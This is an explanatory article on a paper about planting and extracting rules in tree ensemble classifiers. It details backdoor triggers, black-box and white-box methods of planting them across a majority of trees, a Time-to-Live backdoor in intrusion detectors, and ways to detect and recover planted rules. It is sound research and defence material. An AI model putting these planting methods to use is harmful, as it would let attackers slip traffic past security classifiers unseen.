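# Embedding and extracting knowledge in tree ensemble classifiers: the work of Wei Huang, Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang

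## The paper and the problem it sets

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one label. The best-known kind is the random forest, which takes a majority vote among its trees. A tree ensemble normally learns from examples, but whoever trains or edits it can also add a rule that the model would not have learned from them. This can be helpful when, for instance, a doctor knows something about a disease that a small set of patient records may not show. It can also be used to attack the model by planting a backdoor, a rule that makes the model return the attacker's label whenever an input has certain feature values, called the trigger.

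Huang, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Embedding and extraction of knowledge in tree ensemble classifiers*, treat helpful rules and backdoors as one technical problem. They ask whether someone can plant a rule in a tree ensemble without spoiling the model, whether someone else can recover the rule from the finished model, and whether one task is computationally harder than the other. They conclude that planting is computationally easier than recovering, which would give attackers a built-in advantage over defenders.

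All three authors were in the computer science department at Liverpool. Wei Huang was Xiaowei Huang's doctoral student and Xingyu Zhao was a postdoc in the same group, according to Xiaowei Huang's University of Liverpool page, which also lists the paper under an earlier title with "Synthesis" in place of "Extraction". A preprint appeared in October 2020, and the journal *Machine Learning* published the final version online on 24 November 2021 and in print in volume 111 in 2022. Xiaowei Huang had previously worked on verifying neural networks. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presented one of the first tools that use a logic solver to search exhaustively for small changes to an image that change the network's classification.

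### Trees, forests and votes

A decision tree applies one test at a time. Each internal node compares a single feature of the input with a constant, and the result determines which branch to follow. The leaf at the end carries a label. Each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule that assigns the leaf's label to any input that meets all the conditions along the path. Every input follows exactly one path, so a tree is a list of rules that never overlap.

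Take three made-up trees that label network connections:

- Tree 1: if the connection has more than 100 packets, "attack"; otherwise "normal".
- Tree 2: if it lasts at most 2 seconds and carries more than 5,000 bytes, "attack"; otherwise "normal".
- Tree 3: if it carries more than 20,000 bytes, "attack"; otherwise "normal".

A one-second connection with 150 packets and 9,000 bytes gets "attack" from the first tree, "attack" from the second and "normal" from the third. The forest returns "attack", two votes to one. In symbols, for a forest $M$ of $n$ trees $T_1, \dots, T_n$,

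$$M(x) = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(T_i(x), y)$$

where $I$ is 1 if tree $i$ gives label $y$ to input $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Whoever controls two of the three trees controls the verdict, a fact that the planting methods exploit.

In a real random forest, each tree learns from its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and the vote cancels many of them.

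To describe how the whole forest classifies an input, Huang and colleagues define a joint path as one path from each tree, together with the label that wins the vote. The connection above follows the joint path "more than 100 packets, at most 2 seconds, more than 5,000 but at most 20,000 bytes, therefore attack". The toy trees have two, three and two paths, which makes twelve combinations. Two of these are contradictory, since no connection can carry both under 5,000 and over 20,000 bytes. Each added tree multiplies the number of combinations. A hundred trees with only two paths each give $2^{100}$ combinations before contradictory ones are excluded, and real trees can have thousands of leaves.

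### Forests in intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Huang and colleagues call the random forest the most important machine-learning method for this job, citing Resende and Drummond's *A Survey of Random Forest Based Methods for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019). More recently, *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports 95.08% accuracy for a forest on UNSW-NB15, a standard collection of labelled traffic, against 89.53% for logistic regression and 81.47% for naive Bayes, two simpler statistical methods.

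Neural networks have not clearly displaced tree ensembles. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a transformer designed for tabular data trailed tree ensembles by less than one percentage point on three of four traffic datasets. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) attributes the popularity of forests to their tolerance of irrelevant features and their ability to handle mixed types of data.

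However, these models perform worse in practice than on benchmarks. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a forest that performed strongly on its benchmark but raised almost no alarms on a laboratory network, where Suricata, a conventional detection tool, produced most of the useful detections.

Outsourcing gives an attacker the chance to insert a backdoor. Training a good detector takes a lot of data and computing power, so a company may well buy one ready-made. Huang and colleagues worry about "Learning as a Service", where a customer uploads a dataset and a provider sends back a trained model. The provider can plant a rule before delivery and keep control of the model after the customer owns it. A customer who tests the model on ordinary data sees nothing wrong.

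Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) had already shown that this works on forests in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*. The attacker they imagined was a security company that builds a bypass into the detectors it sells, for profit or for a government. They chose the Time-to-Live value as the trigger, a counter in every internet packet that stops it from circling the network forever. The counter almost never varies within one flow of traffic. It varied in only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in a second dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, each of which holds more than two million flows. The attacker doctors the training data so that the model learns to treat flows with a varying counter as harmless, then changes the counter of an attack's first packet by one.

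With forests of 100 trees, trigger accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get the planted label, was 1.000 on both datasets. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary test inputs, was 0.990 and 0.997. Bachl and colleagues did not report figures for the same forests without the backdoor. They instead cited earlier published results to argue that the backdoor had not made detection worse.

Bachl and colleagues also proposed a defence, which prunes the leaves that clean validation data seldom or never reaches, on the theory that a backdoor uses parts of the tree that ordinary traffic doesn't. On UNSW-NB15, pruning reduced trigger accuracy towards zero, and clean accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed. On CIC-IDS-2017, trigger accuracy was still about 30% after pruning. They attribute this to ordinary flows in that dataset whose counters also vary, making backdoored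 traffic hard to separate from regular traffic.

Poisoned data can also reach a victim without a dishonest vendor. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a public platform such as Kaggle and waits for someone to train on it. According to the same paper, researchers consider backdoors in intrusion detection hard to inject but potentially high-impact.

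The Vienna experiments used a single trigger, planted it through the training data, and removed it without reconstructing it. Plots of a model's output against one feature at a time did reveal a suspicious dip, but a person has to look at the right plot and notice it. Huang and colleagues wanted methods for embedding any rule of a general form, including one that writes it directly into trained trees, and a procedure that lets the defender recover the rule.

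### The knowledge formula

The general form is this, which Huang and colleagues call knowledge and write as $\kappa$:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in G} f_i \in [l_i, u_i]\Big) \Rightarrow y_G$$

Here $G$ is a chosen set of features, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper limits for feature $f_i$, and $y_G$ is a label. This means that every input whose features in $G$ all lie within their limits gets the label $y_G$, whatever its other features are. The Vienna backdoor fits this form with one feature (the variation in the Time-to-Live counter), a narrow range just above zero, and the label "normal".

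The paper's own example of a backdoor uses MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. An image has 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The trigger is a white patch near the bottom right corner:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in \{24,25\},\, j \in \{25,26\}} f_{(i,j)} \in [1-\epsilon, 1]\Big) \Rightarrow y_8$$

with $\epsilon$ a small number. If those four pixels are white or nearly white, the model answers 8. The other 780 pixels can show a 3, a 7 or anything else.

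The helpful example is local robustness. Classifiers often change their answer when someone nudges an input very slightly, and a user may want a guarantee that this can't happen around some important input $x$. Suppose that no feature may move by more than $d$. The corresponding rule is

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in F} f_i \in [f_i(x)-d,\ f_i(x)+d]\Big) \Rightarrow M(x)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ in $x$. Every input within distance $d$ of $x$ keeps the label that the model gives to $x$. As written, the formula protects that label whether or not it is correct, so someone who plants it around an input the model gets wrong has only made the mistake sturdier.

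Both rules are boxes in the input space. The robustness box is tiny in every direction and surrounds one point. The backdoor box is thin in four directions and unlimited in the other 780, so it can contain an image of any digit. Trees also cut the input space into boxes, because each node compares one feature with one constant, so the rule format suits them well. But a single box can't capture a trigger such as "this pixel is brighter than its neighbour", which depends on a relation between two features.

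### Three criteria for a successful planting

Write $\kappa(M)$ for the model after planting and $D_{test}$ for a set of ordinary test inputs. The first criterion, preservation, requires that clean accuracy barely drops:

$$acc(M, D_{test}) - acc(\kappa(M), D_{test}) \le \alpha_p$$

Huang and colleagues leave the tolerance $\alpha_p$ to the user. Accuracy can also stay high when a classifier misses many examples of a rare label. The backdoored Vienna forest had 0.990 accuracy on UNSW-NB15 but caught only 85% of attacks, and it could have missed many more without losing much accuracy. Four of the six datasets that Huang and colleagues use also have a rare label.

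Verifiability has no tolerance. It starts from triggered inputs, which the paper calls KE inputs, for "knowledge-enhanced". To make one, take an ordinary input $x$ and move each feature that violates the formula to the nearest edge of its required range, leaving everything else alone. For the white patch, a pixel at 0.2 goes up to $1-\epsilon$ and a pixel already at 1 stays put. Doing this to the whole test set gives $\kappa D_{test}$, and the requirement is

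$$acc(\kappa(M), \kappa D_{test}) = 1.0$$

with the planted label counting as the right answer. One failure in ten thousand is a failure.

These two criteria can conflict. A clean input that happens to satisfy the formula also gets the planted label, which lowers clean accuracy if that label is wrong. A rule that covers only rare inputs has little effect on clean accuracy, but one that covers common inputs lowers it more, unless its label is correct for them.

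Stealthiness matters only for attacks, since a hospital that adds expert knowledge to its own model has no reason to hide it. The paper defines stealthiness in one sentence, "It is hard to differentiate M and κ(M)", without a formula or threshold. Huang and colleagues take what they call a pragmatic approach and require the planted rule to evade detection. Experiments can show only that the rule evades the detectors tested, and a better detector could still find it. Huang and colleagues therefore also want support from the theory of computation.

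### Solvers and complexity classes

Their recovery method relies on a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a set of logical formulas with arithmetic all true at once, and returns such values if they exist. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes the usual way to check a system with an SMT solver, which is to encode the system and the desired property as a formula and let the solver either prove the property or produce a counterexample.

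The toy forest shows both outcomes. If a solver searches for a connection with more than 100 packets that the forest labels "normal", it would find one, perhaps with 150 packets, 5 seconds and 3,000 bytes, because trees 2 and 3 then outvote tree 1. If the connection must also have more than 20,000 bytes, the solver would find that none exists, because trees 1 and 3 both return "attack" and form a majority. This second result covers every possible connection, which no amount of testing on samples could do.

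Complexity classes describe how the time needed for such work grows with the size of the model. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, on grids of any size, is the standard example, because a filled grid is easy to check but may be hard to fill in. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for all of them.

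Nobody knows such a method, and without one the number of steps can become enormous. At size 60, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 3,600, while one that takes $2^n$ needs more than a billion billion. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in November 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases. Many individual cases can be solved quickly, which is why SMT solvers are useful in practice.

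Huang and colleagues classify planting a rule as a problem in P and recovering it as NP-complete, and they treat this difference as evidence that a planted rule is stealthy.

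## How a rule is planted in a forest

Planting is cheap because anyone who can read a decision tree can work out which of its paths a triggered input could follow. Huang and colleagues compare the conditions along each path with the conditions in the rule $\kappa$ and sort the paths of a tree $T$ into three sets:

- $\Sigma_1(T)$: the path tests none of the features in the rule.
- $\Sigma_2(T)$: the path tests at least one of them, and some input could satisfy both the path and the rule.
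- $\Sigma_3(T)$: the path tests at least one of them and contradicts the rule.

A triggered input satisfies the rule, so it can't follow a path that contradicts it. It must follow a path in $\Sigma_1(T)$ or $\Sigma_2(T)$. If all of those end in the planted label, every triggered input gets that label, and the tree meets the verifiability criterion. The obstacles are the unlearned paths, which a triggered input could follow but which end in some other label:

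$$\mathcal{U} = \{\sigma \in \Sigma_1(T) \cup \Sigma_2(T) : con(\sigma) \neq con(\kappa)\}$$

Here $con$ means the label at the end of a path or a rule. Both planting methods try to empty this set.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with Iris, a classic dataset of flowers from three species. The rule is that a flower with sepal width 2.5 and petal width 0.7 is a versicolor. Their tree has eight paths, given here with redundant conditions removed:

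| Conditions along the path | Label | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Petal length at most 2.6 | setosa | no shared feature |
| Petal length over 2.6 and at most 4.95, petal width at most 1.65 | versicolor | consistent |
| Petal length over 4.95, petal width at most 1.55 | virginica | consistent |
| Petal length over 2.6 and at most 4.95, petal width over 1.65 and at most 1.75 | virginica | contradictory |
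| Petal length over 4.95, petal width over 1.55 and at most 1.75 | versicolor | contradictory |
| Petal length over 2.6, petal width over 1.75 (three paths) | virginica or versicolor | contradictory |

The unlearned paths are the one that ends in "setosa" and the one that ends in "virginica" and requires a petal width of at most 1.55. Changing the labels on their leaves would plant the rule but ruin the classifier, because ordinary setosas follow the first path. Whoever plants the rule has to separate the triggered inputs from the ordinary ones that share their path.

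### Retraining on altered examples

The black-box method plants the rule by adding training data. For each unlearned path, it picks a random training example that follows the path, changes the example so that it satisfies the rule, and gives it the planted label. It then retrains the tree with the new examples and looks for unlearned paths again. It stops when none are left or after a preset number of rounds.

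Suppose the method picks a setosa with sepal width 3.5, petal width 0.2 and petal length 1.4. It makes a copy with sepal width 2.5, petal width 0.7 and the same petal length, and labels the copy "versicolor". It does the same with a flower from the virginica path.

The retrained tree that Huang and colleagues print no longer tests petal length first. It classifies a flower as setosa if its petal width is at most 0.65, and as versicolor if it is over 0.65 and up to 1.05. The versicolor range includes every flower that satisfies the rule, but the tree doesn't test sepal width. It has learned a simpler and broader rule than intended, because nothing in the new data showed that sepal width mattered.

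Retraining can also rearrange the whole tree and create new unlearned paths, so the method has no guarantee. In practice it needed between one and two added examples per unlearned path.

Here "black-box" means only that the planter can't change the training algorithm. The name is odd because it usually describes an attacker who sees only a model's outputs, while this planter reads every path of the trained tree. In a forest, the planter also adds the examples after each tree has drawn its own random sample of the training data, so each chosen tree gets examples made for its own unlearned paths. A dishonest vendor could do that, but someone who uploads a poisoned dataset for a victim to train on could not. Huang and colleagues did not test the poisoned-dataset attack.

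Poisoning the training data can plant a rule in a forest. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) stamped a white 3×3-pixel square on some of 8,000 MNIST training images, relabelled those images as 0, and trained a forest of 100 trees on the data. With 5% of the images poisoned, the forest classified every test image of another digit as 0 when it carried the square. Accuracy on clean images was 0.9480, against 0.9475 without poisoning. The attack also succeeded every time at 10% and 20%. They tested only one conspicuous trigger, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work for every rule the formula can express.

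### Editing the finished tree

The white-box method edits the tree directly and leaves the training data unchanged. At a node on an unlearned path, it inserts a check for whether one of the rule's features lies in a narrow range around the required value $b$. The check consists of two ordinary tests, $f \le b-\epsilon$ and $f \le b+\epsilon$. An input inside the range goes to a new leaf with the planted label. Any other input continues to the subtree it would have reached without the check.

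This turns one unlearned path into three. One ends in the planted label, and the other two contradict the rule, so no triggered input can follow them. The inserted range should be slightly wider than the rule's range, because the inserted range excludes its lower edge and a triggered input often sits exactly on the edge of the rule's range.

In the Iris tree, the two edits go directly above the setosa leaf and the virginica leaf. Suppose both check petal width, with $\epsilon = 0.01$. The tree still classifies a short-petalled flower with petal width 0.2 as setosa, but it now classifies one with petal width 0.7 as versicolor. Outside a narrow range around 0.7, its predictions are the same as before.

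In a bigger tree, one edit can fix many paths if it sits higher up. The algorithm therefore climbs from an unlearned leaf towards the root, collects the nodes where an edit is allowed, and picks one at random. Two conditions stop the climb:

- Some path through the node is not unlearned. An edit there would add needless tests to paths that already end in the planted label, or change how the tree treats inputs that have nothing to do with the rule.
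- The part of the tree below the node already tests every feature in the rule. A further test on the same feature could contradict one of those below it.

Each unlearned path goes through only one edit, so the tree becomes at most two levels deeper. An edit high in the tree is also harder to remove by pruning than one at a leaf.

### Dividing the rule among a majority of trees

A forest decides by vote, so the planter need not touch every tree. With $n$ trees, it is enough to edit

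$$q = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$$

of them, which is 51 out of 100. If those 51 trees all give the planted label to every triggered input, the other 49 can't outvote them, whatever they answer.

Each edited tree can also contain only part of the rule, such as the condition on a single feature. A triggered input satisfies every condition, so all 51 edited trees still return the planted label. Ordinary inputs usually satisfy few or none of the conditions, so the vote leaves most of their predictions unchanged.

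If a rule has three features and the forest has 100 trees, the planter edits 51 trees, 17 for each feature. An ordinary input that matches only one of the features gets the planted label from 17 trees, and the other 83 vote as they normally would. If there are only two possible labels, 34 of those 83 trees would also have to vote for the planted label for it to win, which is unlikely in an accurate forest when that label is wrong.

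An input that matches two features is at greater risk of getting the planted label. It gets 34 votes for that label, and 17 more from the remaining 66 trees are enough for a majority. With more than two labels, even fewer can be enough. If the 66 trees split evenly between two other labels, the planted label wins with 34 votes to 33 for each of the others.

Huang and colleagues argue that preservation is likely because a misclassified clean input would have to be compatible with the planted condition in all $q$ edited trees at once. The example shows that this is too optimistic, since planted votes can combine with the forest's ordinary mistakes. Their general point still holds, because an input that the forest classifies by a wide margin can keep its label despite 17 stray votes, and often despite 34. But they acknowledge that preservation is not guaranteed, and inputs originally classified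 by a narrow margin are the most likely to change label.

The majority argument also depends on each tree having one equal vote. Huang and colleagues suggest that their methods extend to boosted trees such as XGBoost, another common kind of tree ensemble. Those models add up numerical scores from their trees, so a few trees with large scores can outweigh the rest. Editing just over half of the trees therefore doesn't guarantee the planted result unless the planter also sets the scores of the new leaves high enough. For regression trees, which average numerical predictions, Huang and colleagues do say that the planter has to edit every tree. They ran their experiments only on single decision trees and random forests.

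### How well it worked

The experiments used six datasets: Iris, MNIST, Breast Cancer (tumour measurements), Cod-RNA (RNA sequences), Sensorless (faults in electric motors) and a sample from Microsoft's malware prediction competition. They have between 4 and 784 features and between 112 and 60,000 training examples. For each dataset, Huang and colleagues generated 20 random rules by choosing some features, a value for each within the range seen in training, and a label. They planted the rules one at a time and averaged the results.

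Trigger accuracy after planting was 1.000 on every dataset with both methods. The rest of the results for forests were:

| Dataset | Trees | Trigger accuracy before | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, black-box | Clean accuracy, white-box | Seconds, black-box | Seconds, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 0.364 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.117 | 0.056 |
| Breast Cancer | 200 | 0.475 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.952 | 1.522 | 0.558 |
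| Cod-RNA | 100 | 0.305 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 382.8 | 49.18 |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.096 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 15,261 | 1,831 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 0.092 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1,001 | 173 |
| Malware | 300 | 0.562 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 1,289 | 489 |

On an ordinary PC, planting one rule on MNIST took more than four hours by retraining (the black-box method) and about half an hour by editing the trees. Retraining added about 2,500 examples per tree, roughly 4% of the size of the training set.

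Voting among the trees helped preserve clean accuracy. Black-box planting lowered the clean accuracy of a single Iris tree from 0.956 to 0.948, while the Iris forest lost only 0.001. When Huang and colleagues compared 500 planted trees with 500 planted forests on each dataset, the change in clean accuracy varied much less among the forests.

However, random rules make preservation fairly easy. A real tumour or image seldom has a randomly chosen value in even one randomly chosen feature, so few clean inputs are affected by any of the edits. Random rules are therefore a reasonable test for a backdoor with a rare trigger, but a weaker one for a doctor's rule that covers many ordinary patients.

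The Cod-RNA figures are hard to reconcile with the published white-box algorithm. The forest had about 390 unlearned paths per tree, and the method removed them with an average of 3.6 edits. Each edit would have to sit above roughly a hundred leaves that all carry the wrong label. But Cod-RNA has only two labels, and a tree normally stops splitting once all the examples at a node have the same label, so such large branches should be rare. Perhaps the code places edits more freely than the printed algorithm allows. This wouldn't undermine the measured accuracies, but it would matter to anyone reimplementing the method from the paper.

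On Sensorless, the black-box method's trigger accuracy fell as more rules were planted in the same forest, from 1.000 with one rule to 0.922 with five and 0.889 with nine. The white-box method's trigger accuracy stayed at 1.000. On the malware data, the black-box method still reached 0.998 with nine rules, though clean accuracy dropped by about 0.006.

The white-box method is reliable, but each rule can make the trees two levels deeper. It also loses most of its speed advantage when there are many rules. Nine rules on Sensorless took 16,583 seconds by editing and 21,024 by retraining, whereas editing was almost six times as fast for one rule. Huang and colleagues say they designed the methods for a few concise rules, and that an attacker who plants many would be easier to catch.

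### Protecting chosen inputs

The same methods can make a forest more stable around particular inputs. In an experiment, Huang and colleagues picked 200 random training points from each dataset (Iris has only 112, so some must have counted more than once) and planted the local robustness rule around them. They then drew many random inputs (for example, 50,000) within distance $d$ of each point to estimate how robust the forest was around that point.

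They compared the results with a method from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which grows robust trees from scratch by changing how a tree chooses its tests. An ordinary learner picks the test that best separates the training examples as they are. This method assumes that an adversary may shift every example by a small amount, and picks the test that does best after the most damaging shifts. In the paper's ten-point example, the ordinary choice classifies eight points correctly, but small shifts can make it wrong on all ten. The robust choice gets seven right however the points shift within that limit. Finding the worst shifts exactly would take too long, so the method approximates them.

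The first four columns of figures give robustness around the chosen points, and the last four give clean accuracy:

| Dataset | Robustness, original forest | Robustness, black-box | Robustness, white-box | Robustness, robust trees | Clean accuracy, original forest | Clean accuracy, black-box | Clean accuracy, white-box | Clean accuracy, robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.956 | 0.975 | 1.000 | – | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 | – |
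| Breast Cancer | 0.942 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.965 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.919 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.863 |
| MNIST | 0.937 | 0.997 | 1.000 | – | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.942 | – |
| Sensorless | 0.928 | 0.951 | 1.000 | – | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | – |
| Malware | 0.725 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

If the inserted ranges are wide enough to cover the distance $d$, the white-box score of 1.000 holds for the whole protected region, because every input there, sampled or not, reaches a planted leaf in a majority of the trees. The black-box method plants a rule about exact values, and how far the protection extends around them depends on where the retrained tree puts its thresholds.

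Wide ranges include more ordinary inputs, which probably explains the loss of clean accuracy on four of the datasets. The loss was largest on the malware data, where accuracy fell from 0.710 to 0.694. The black-box method reached the same robustness there without losing accuracy, so editing was not always the better choice. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether all 200 rules went into one forest or each into its own copy. Embedding nine rules took hours, which suggests separate copies. If so, the table shows the accuracy lost by protecting one point, and protecting many at once could reduce it a good deal more.

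The design of the comparison with robust trees favours planting, because the planter knew which points would be evaluated and wrote a rule for each. A planted rule protects only points within its small region, and elsewhere the forest is about as fragile as before. Chen and colleagues' method has no list of points to protect and tries to make the whole model robust, which Huang and colleagues concede it does more efficiently than planting does. Planting suits someone who wants a guarantee for a few important inputs.

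Huang and colleagues left three datasets out of the comparison, saying that the robust method "currently only works well with binary classification". But Chen and colleagues had reported results for boosted trees on two of the three. On MNIST with all ten digits, the robust method increased the average change needed to fool the model from 0.072 to 0.373, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and accuracy stayed at 0.980. On Sensorless the gain was smaller, from 0.023 to 0.035, and accuracy fell from 0.997 to 0.987. Chen and colleagues tested random forests only on two-label problems, so the remark is more accurate for forests than for the method as a whole.

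The baseline was also becoming outdated by the time the paper came out. In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) had introduced GROOT, which also evaluates each test by its worst case but lets the user balance accuracy for regular users against robustness to attackers. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) treats GROOT and another method, TREANT, as the state of the art among methods that build a tree one test at a time. Huang and colleagues did not compare their planted forests with either method.

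## How a planted rule is extracted, and whether that is harder than planting it

A defender who receives a trained forest has to infer the undisclosed rule from its trees. Huang and colleagues offer an exact method, which scales badly, and a practical one that first narrows the search to suspicious inputs.

### The exact search

A planted rule forces one label whatever the values of the features it doesn't mention, and the exact method looks for that property. For a label $y$, an SMT solver searches for a small set of features $G'$ and a value $b_i$ for each, such that

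$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in G'} x_i \in [b_i-\epsilon,\ b_i+\epsilon]\Big) \Rightarrow M(x) = y$$

The search starts with one feature. If the solver finds nothing for any label, the defender allows another feature and tries again. Huang and colleagues leave the "for all $x$" out of their general formula but include it in their worked example. It is essential because without it any input outside the chosen ranges would satisfy the formula.

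The solver also needs a description of $M$, which Huang and colleagues provide by listing every joint path that ends in $y$. That list can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had already shown how to avoid this growth in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016). They use one variable for each distinct test and one for each leaf, with constraints that make exactly one leaf active in each tree and keep the tests consistent with each other. A forest of 100 trees with 1,000 leaves each then needs 100,000 leaf variables, whereas a list of joint paths could have $1000^{100}$ entries.

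The search also returns rules the forest learned from real data, a second difficulty that a more compact formula doesn't solve. The Iris tree that the black-box method retrained returns "setosa" whenever petal width is at most 0.65. A search limited to one feature would succeed at once with a petal width of 0.2, a rule that comes from real flowers. The same tree returns "versicolor" whenever petal width is 0.7, so the search could also stop after finding half of the planted rule. Huang and colleagues treat the first rule the search finds as the planted one, but only someone who knows about irises could tell which rules belong in the tree.

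### Starting from suspicious inputs

The practical method rests on a conjecture that a forest handles triggered inputs in an unusual way, even though it gives them an ordinary label. Huang and colleagues adapt two scores from work on neural networks to detect this. One is the share of trees that disagree with the forest's answer:

$$loss(M,x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(T_i(x), M(x))$$

If 51 edited trees vote for the planted label and the other 49 vote against it, the score is 0.49. An ordinary input on which 95 of 100 trees agree scores 0.05. The defender flags an input if its score exceeds the average on clean test data by a chosen margin. This works because the attacker edits only a bare majority of the trees, so an attacker who edited more could lower the score.

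The other score compares joint paths:

$$AS(M,\tilde{x},D_{train}) = \max_{\substack{x \in D_{train} \\ M(x)=M(\tilde{x})}} S(\sigma_M(\tilde{x}),\ \sigma_M(x))$$

Here $\sigma_M(x)$ is the joint path that $x$ follows, and $S$ is the similarity of two joint paths on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender finds the training example with the same predicted label and the most similar joint path, and flags the input if their similarity is low. A 3 with a trigger that makes the forest classify it as an 8 probably follows a joint path unlike that of any real 8. Computing the score requires clean training data, which a customer who uploaded the data would have.

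Huang and colleagues evaluate both scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. They describe the AUC values for both scores as "very high". But AUC doesn't depend on how rare triggered inputs are. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, a detector that catches every triggered input and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones raises about 100 false alarms for each triggered input it catches.

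Huang and colleagues therefore use the flagged inputs only as a starting point. The defender collects the joint paths that these inputs follow, a set written $\Sigma'(M,y)$. The solver then takes training examples $x$ and looks for altered versions $x'$ such that

$$\|x'-x\|_0 \le m \quad\text{and}\quad x' \text{ follows a joint path in } \Sigma'(M,y)$$

where $\|x'-x\|_0$ is the number of features that differ. Each solution shows which features had to change and to what values. Triggered inputs share the trigger and perhaps little else, so the trigger should be the most frequent change. If no change is frequent enough, the defender raises $m$ by one and repeats the search.

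### What the extraction test recovered

Huang and colleagues tested extraction with one planted rule per dataset. They took 50 ordinary and 50 triggered samples, flagged suspicious ones by their joint paths, and allowed up to three features to change. The table gives the trigger accuracy of the rule recovered after black-box planting. After white-box planting, this accuracy was 1.000 on every dataset.

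| Dataset | Planted conditions | Recovered after black-box planting | Trigger accuracy | Recovered after white-box planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | sepal width 2.5, petal width 0.7 | petal width 0.7 | 0.767 | same as planted |
| Breast Cancer | mean texture 15, area error 50, worst symmetry 0.3 | area error 50.47 | 0.518 | same as planted |
| Cod-RNA | feature 4 = 0.5, feature 7 = 0.6 | both, plus feature 0 = 0.73 | 1.000 | both, plus feature 0 = 0.73 |
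| MNIST | three pixels: 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 | same pixels: 0.12, 0.68, 0.43 | 1.000 | same as planted |
| Sensorless | feature 2 = 0.7, feature 45 = 0.13 | feature 2 = 0.70 | 0.866 | same as planted |
| Malware | feature 2 = 2,978,096, feature 26 = 1,643,100 | feature 2 = 1,857,502, feature 26 = 993,128, plus feature 3 = 97,831 | 1.000 | both, plus feature 3 = 97,830 |

The extracted white-box rules had the right features and values on four of the six datasets, and one unnecessary feature on the other two. The rules planted in those two cases had only two features, so the limit of three changes left room for an extra one. A defender could probably remove the unnecessary feature by dropping each feature in turn and checking whether the rule still works.

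Recovery after black-box planting was weaker. The breast cancer result is close to chance for two labels. Huang and colleagues explain that retraining leaves the forest with a range of valid rules, and the method finds one of them. The malware result fits this explanation, since the recovered values are far from the planted ones but still work every time.

The labels also differ for the Sensorless rule. The planted version leads to "class 5", but both recovered versions lead to label 2, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The recovered white-box rule has perfect trigger accuracy, so an inconsistency in the tables is more likely than a failed extraction.

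The test also favored the defender. Half the samples carried the trigger, whereas a real defender may have none until the attacker uses the backdoor. On MNIST, a joint path through 200 trees tests so many pixels that changing three pixels in one image will seldom put it on another image's joint path. The method still found 21 solutions in one case and 22 in the other, which suggests that the triggered samples were altered copies of training images. Huang and colleagues don't specify where the samples came from. If an attacker put the trigger on new images, there might be no training example close enough to start from.

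### The theorem

The claim that extraction is harder than planting is based on a theorem about the solver's step. Huang and colleagues state that finding a suitable $x'$ is NP-complete, given a set $\Sigma'(M,y)$ of suspected joint paths, a fixed $m$ and a set of training examples.

The problem is in NP because a proposed $x'$ is easy to check. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, they translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three ways to be true, such as

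$$(x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\neg x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$$

The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Setting $x_3$ to true solves this example.

The translation turns each clause into a small tree that tests its three variables and returns "True" if the clause holds. For $n$ clauses, it adds $n-1$ trees that always return "False". "True" then wins the vote only if every clause tree returns it. The example has two clause trees and one tree that always returns "False", so both clauses must hold for "True" to win.

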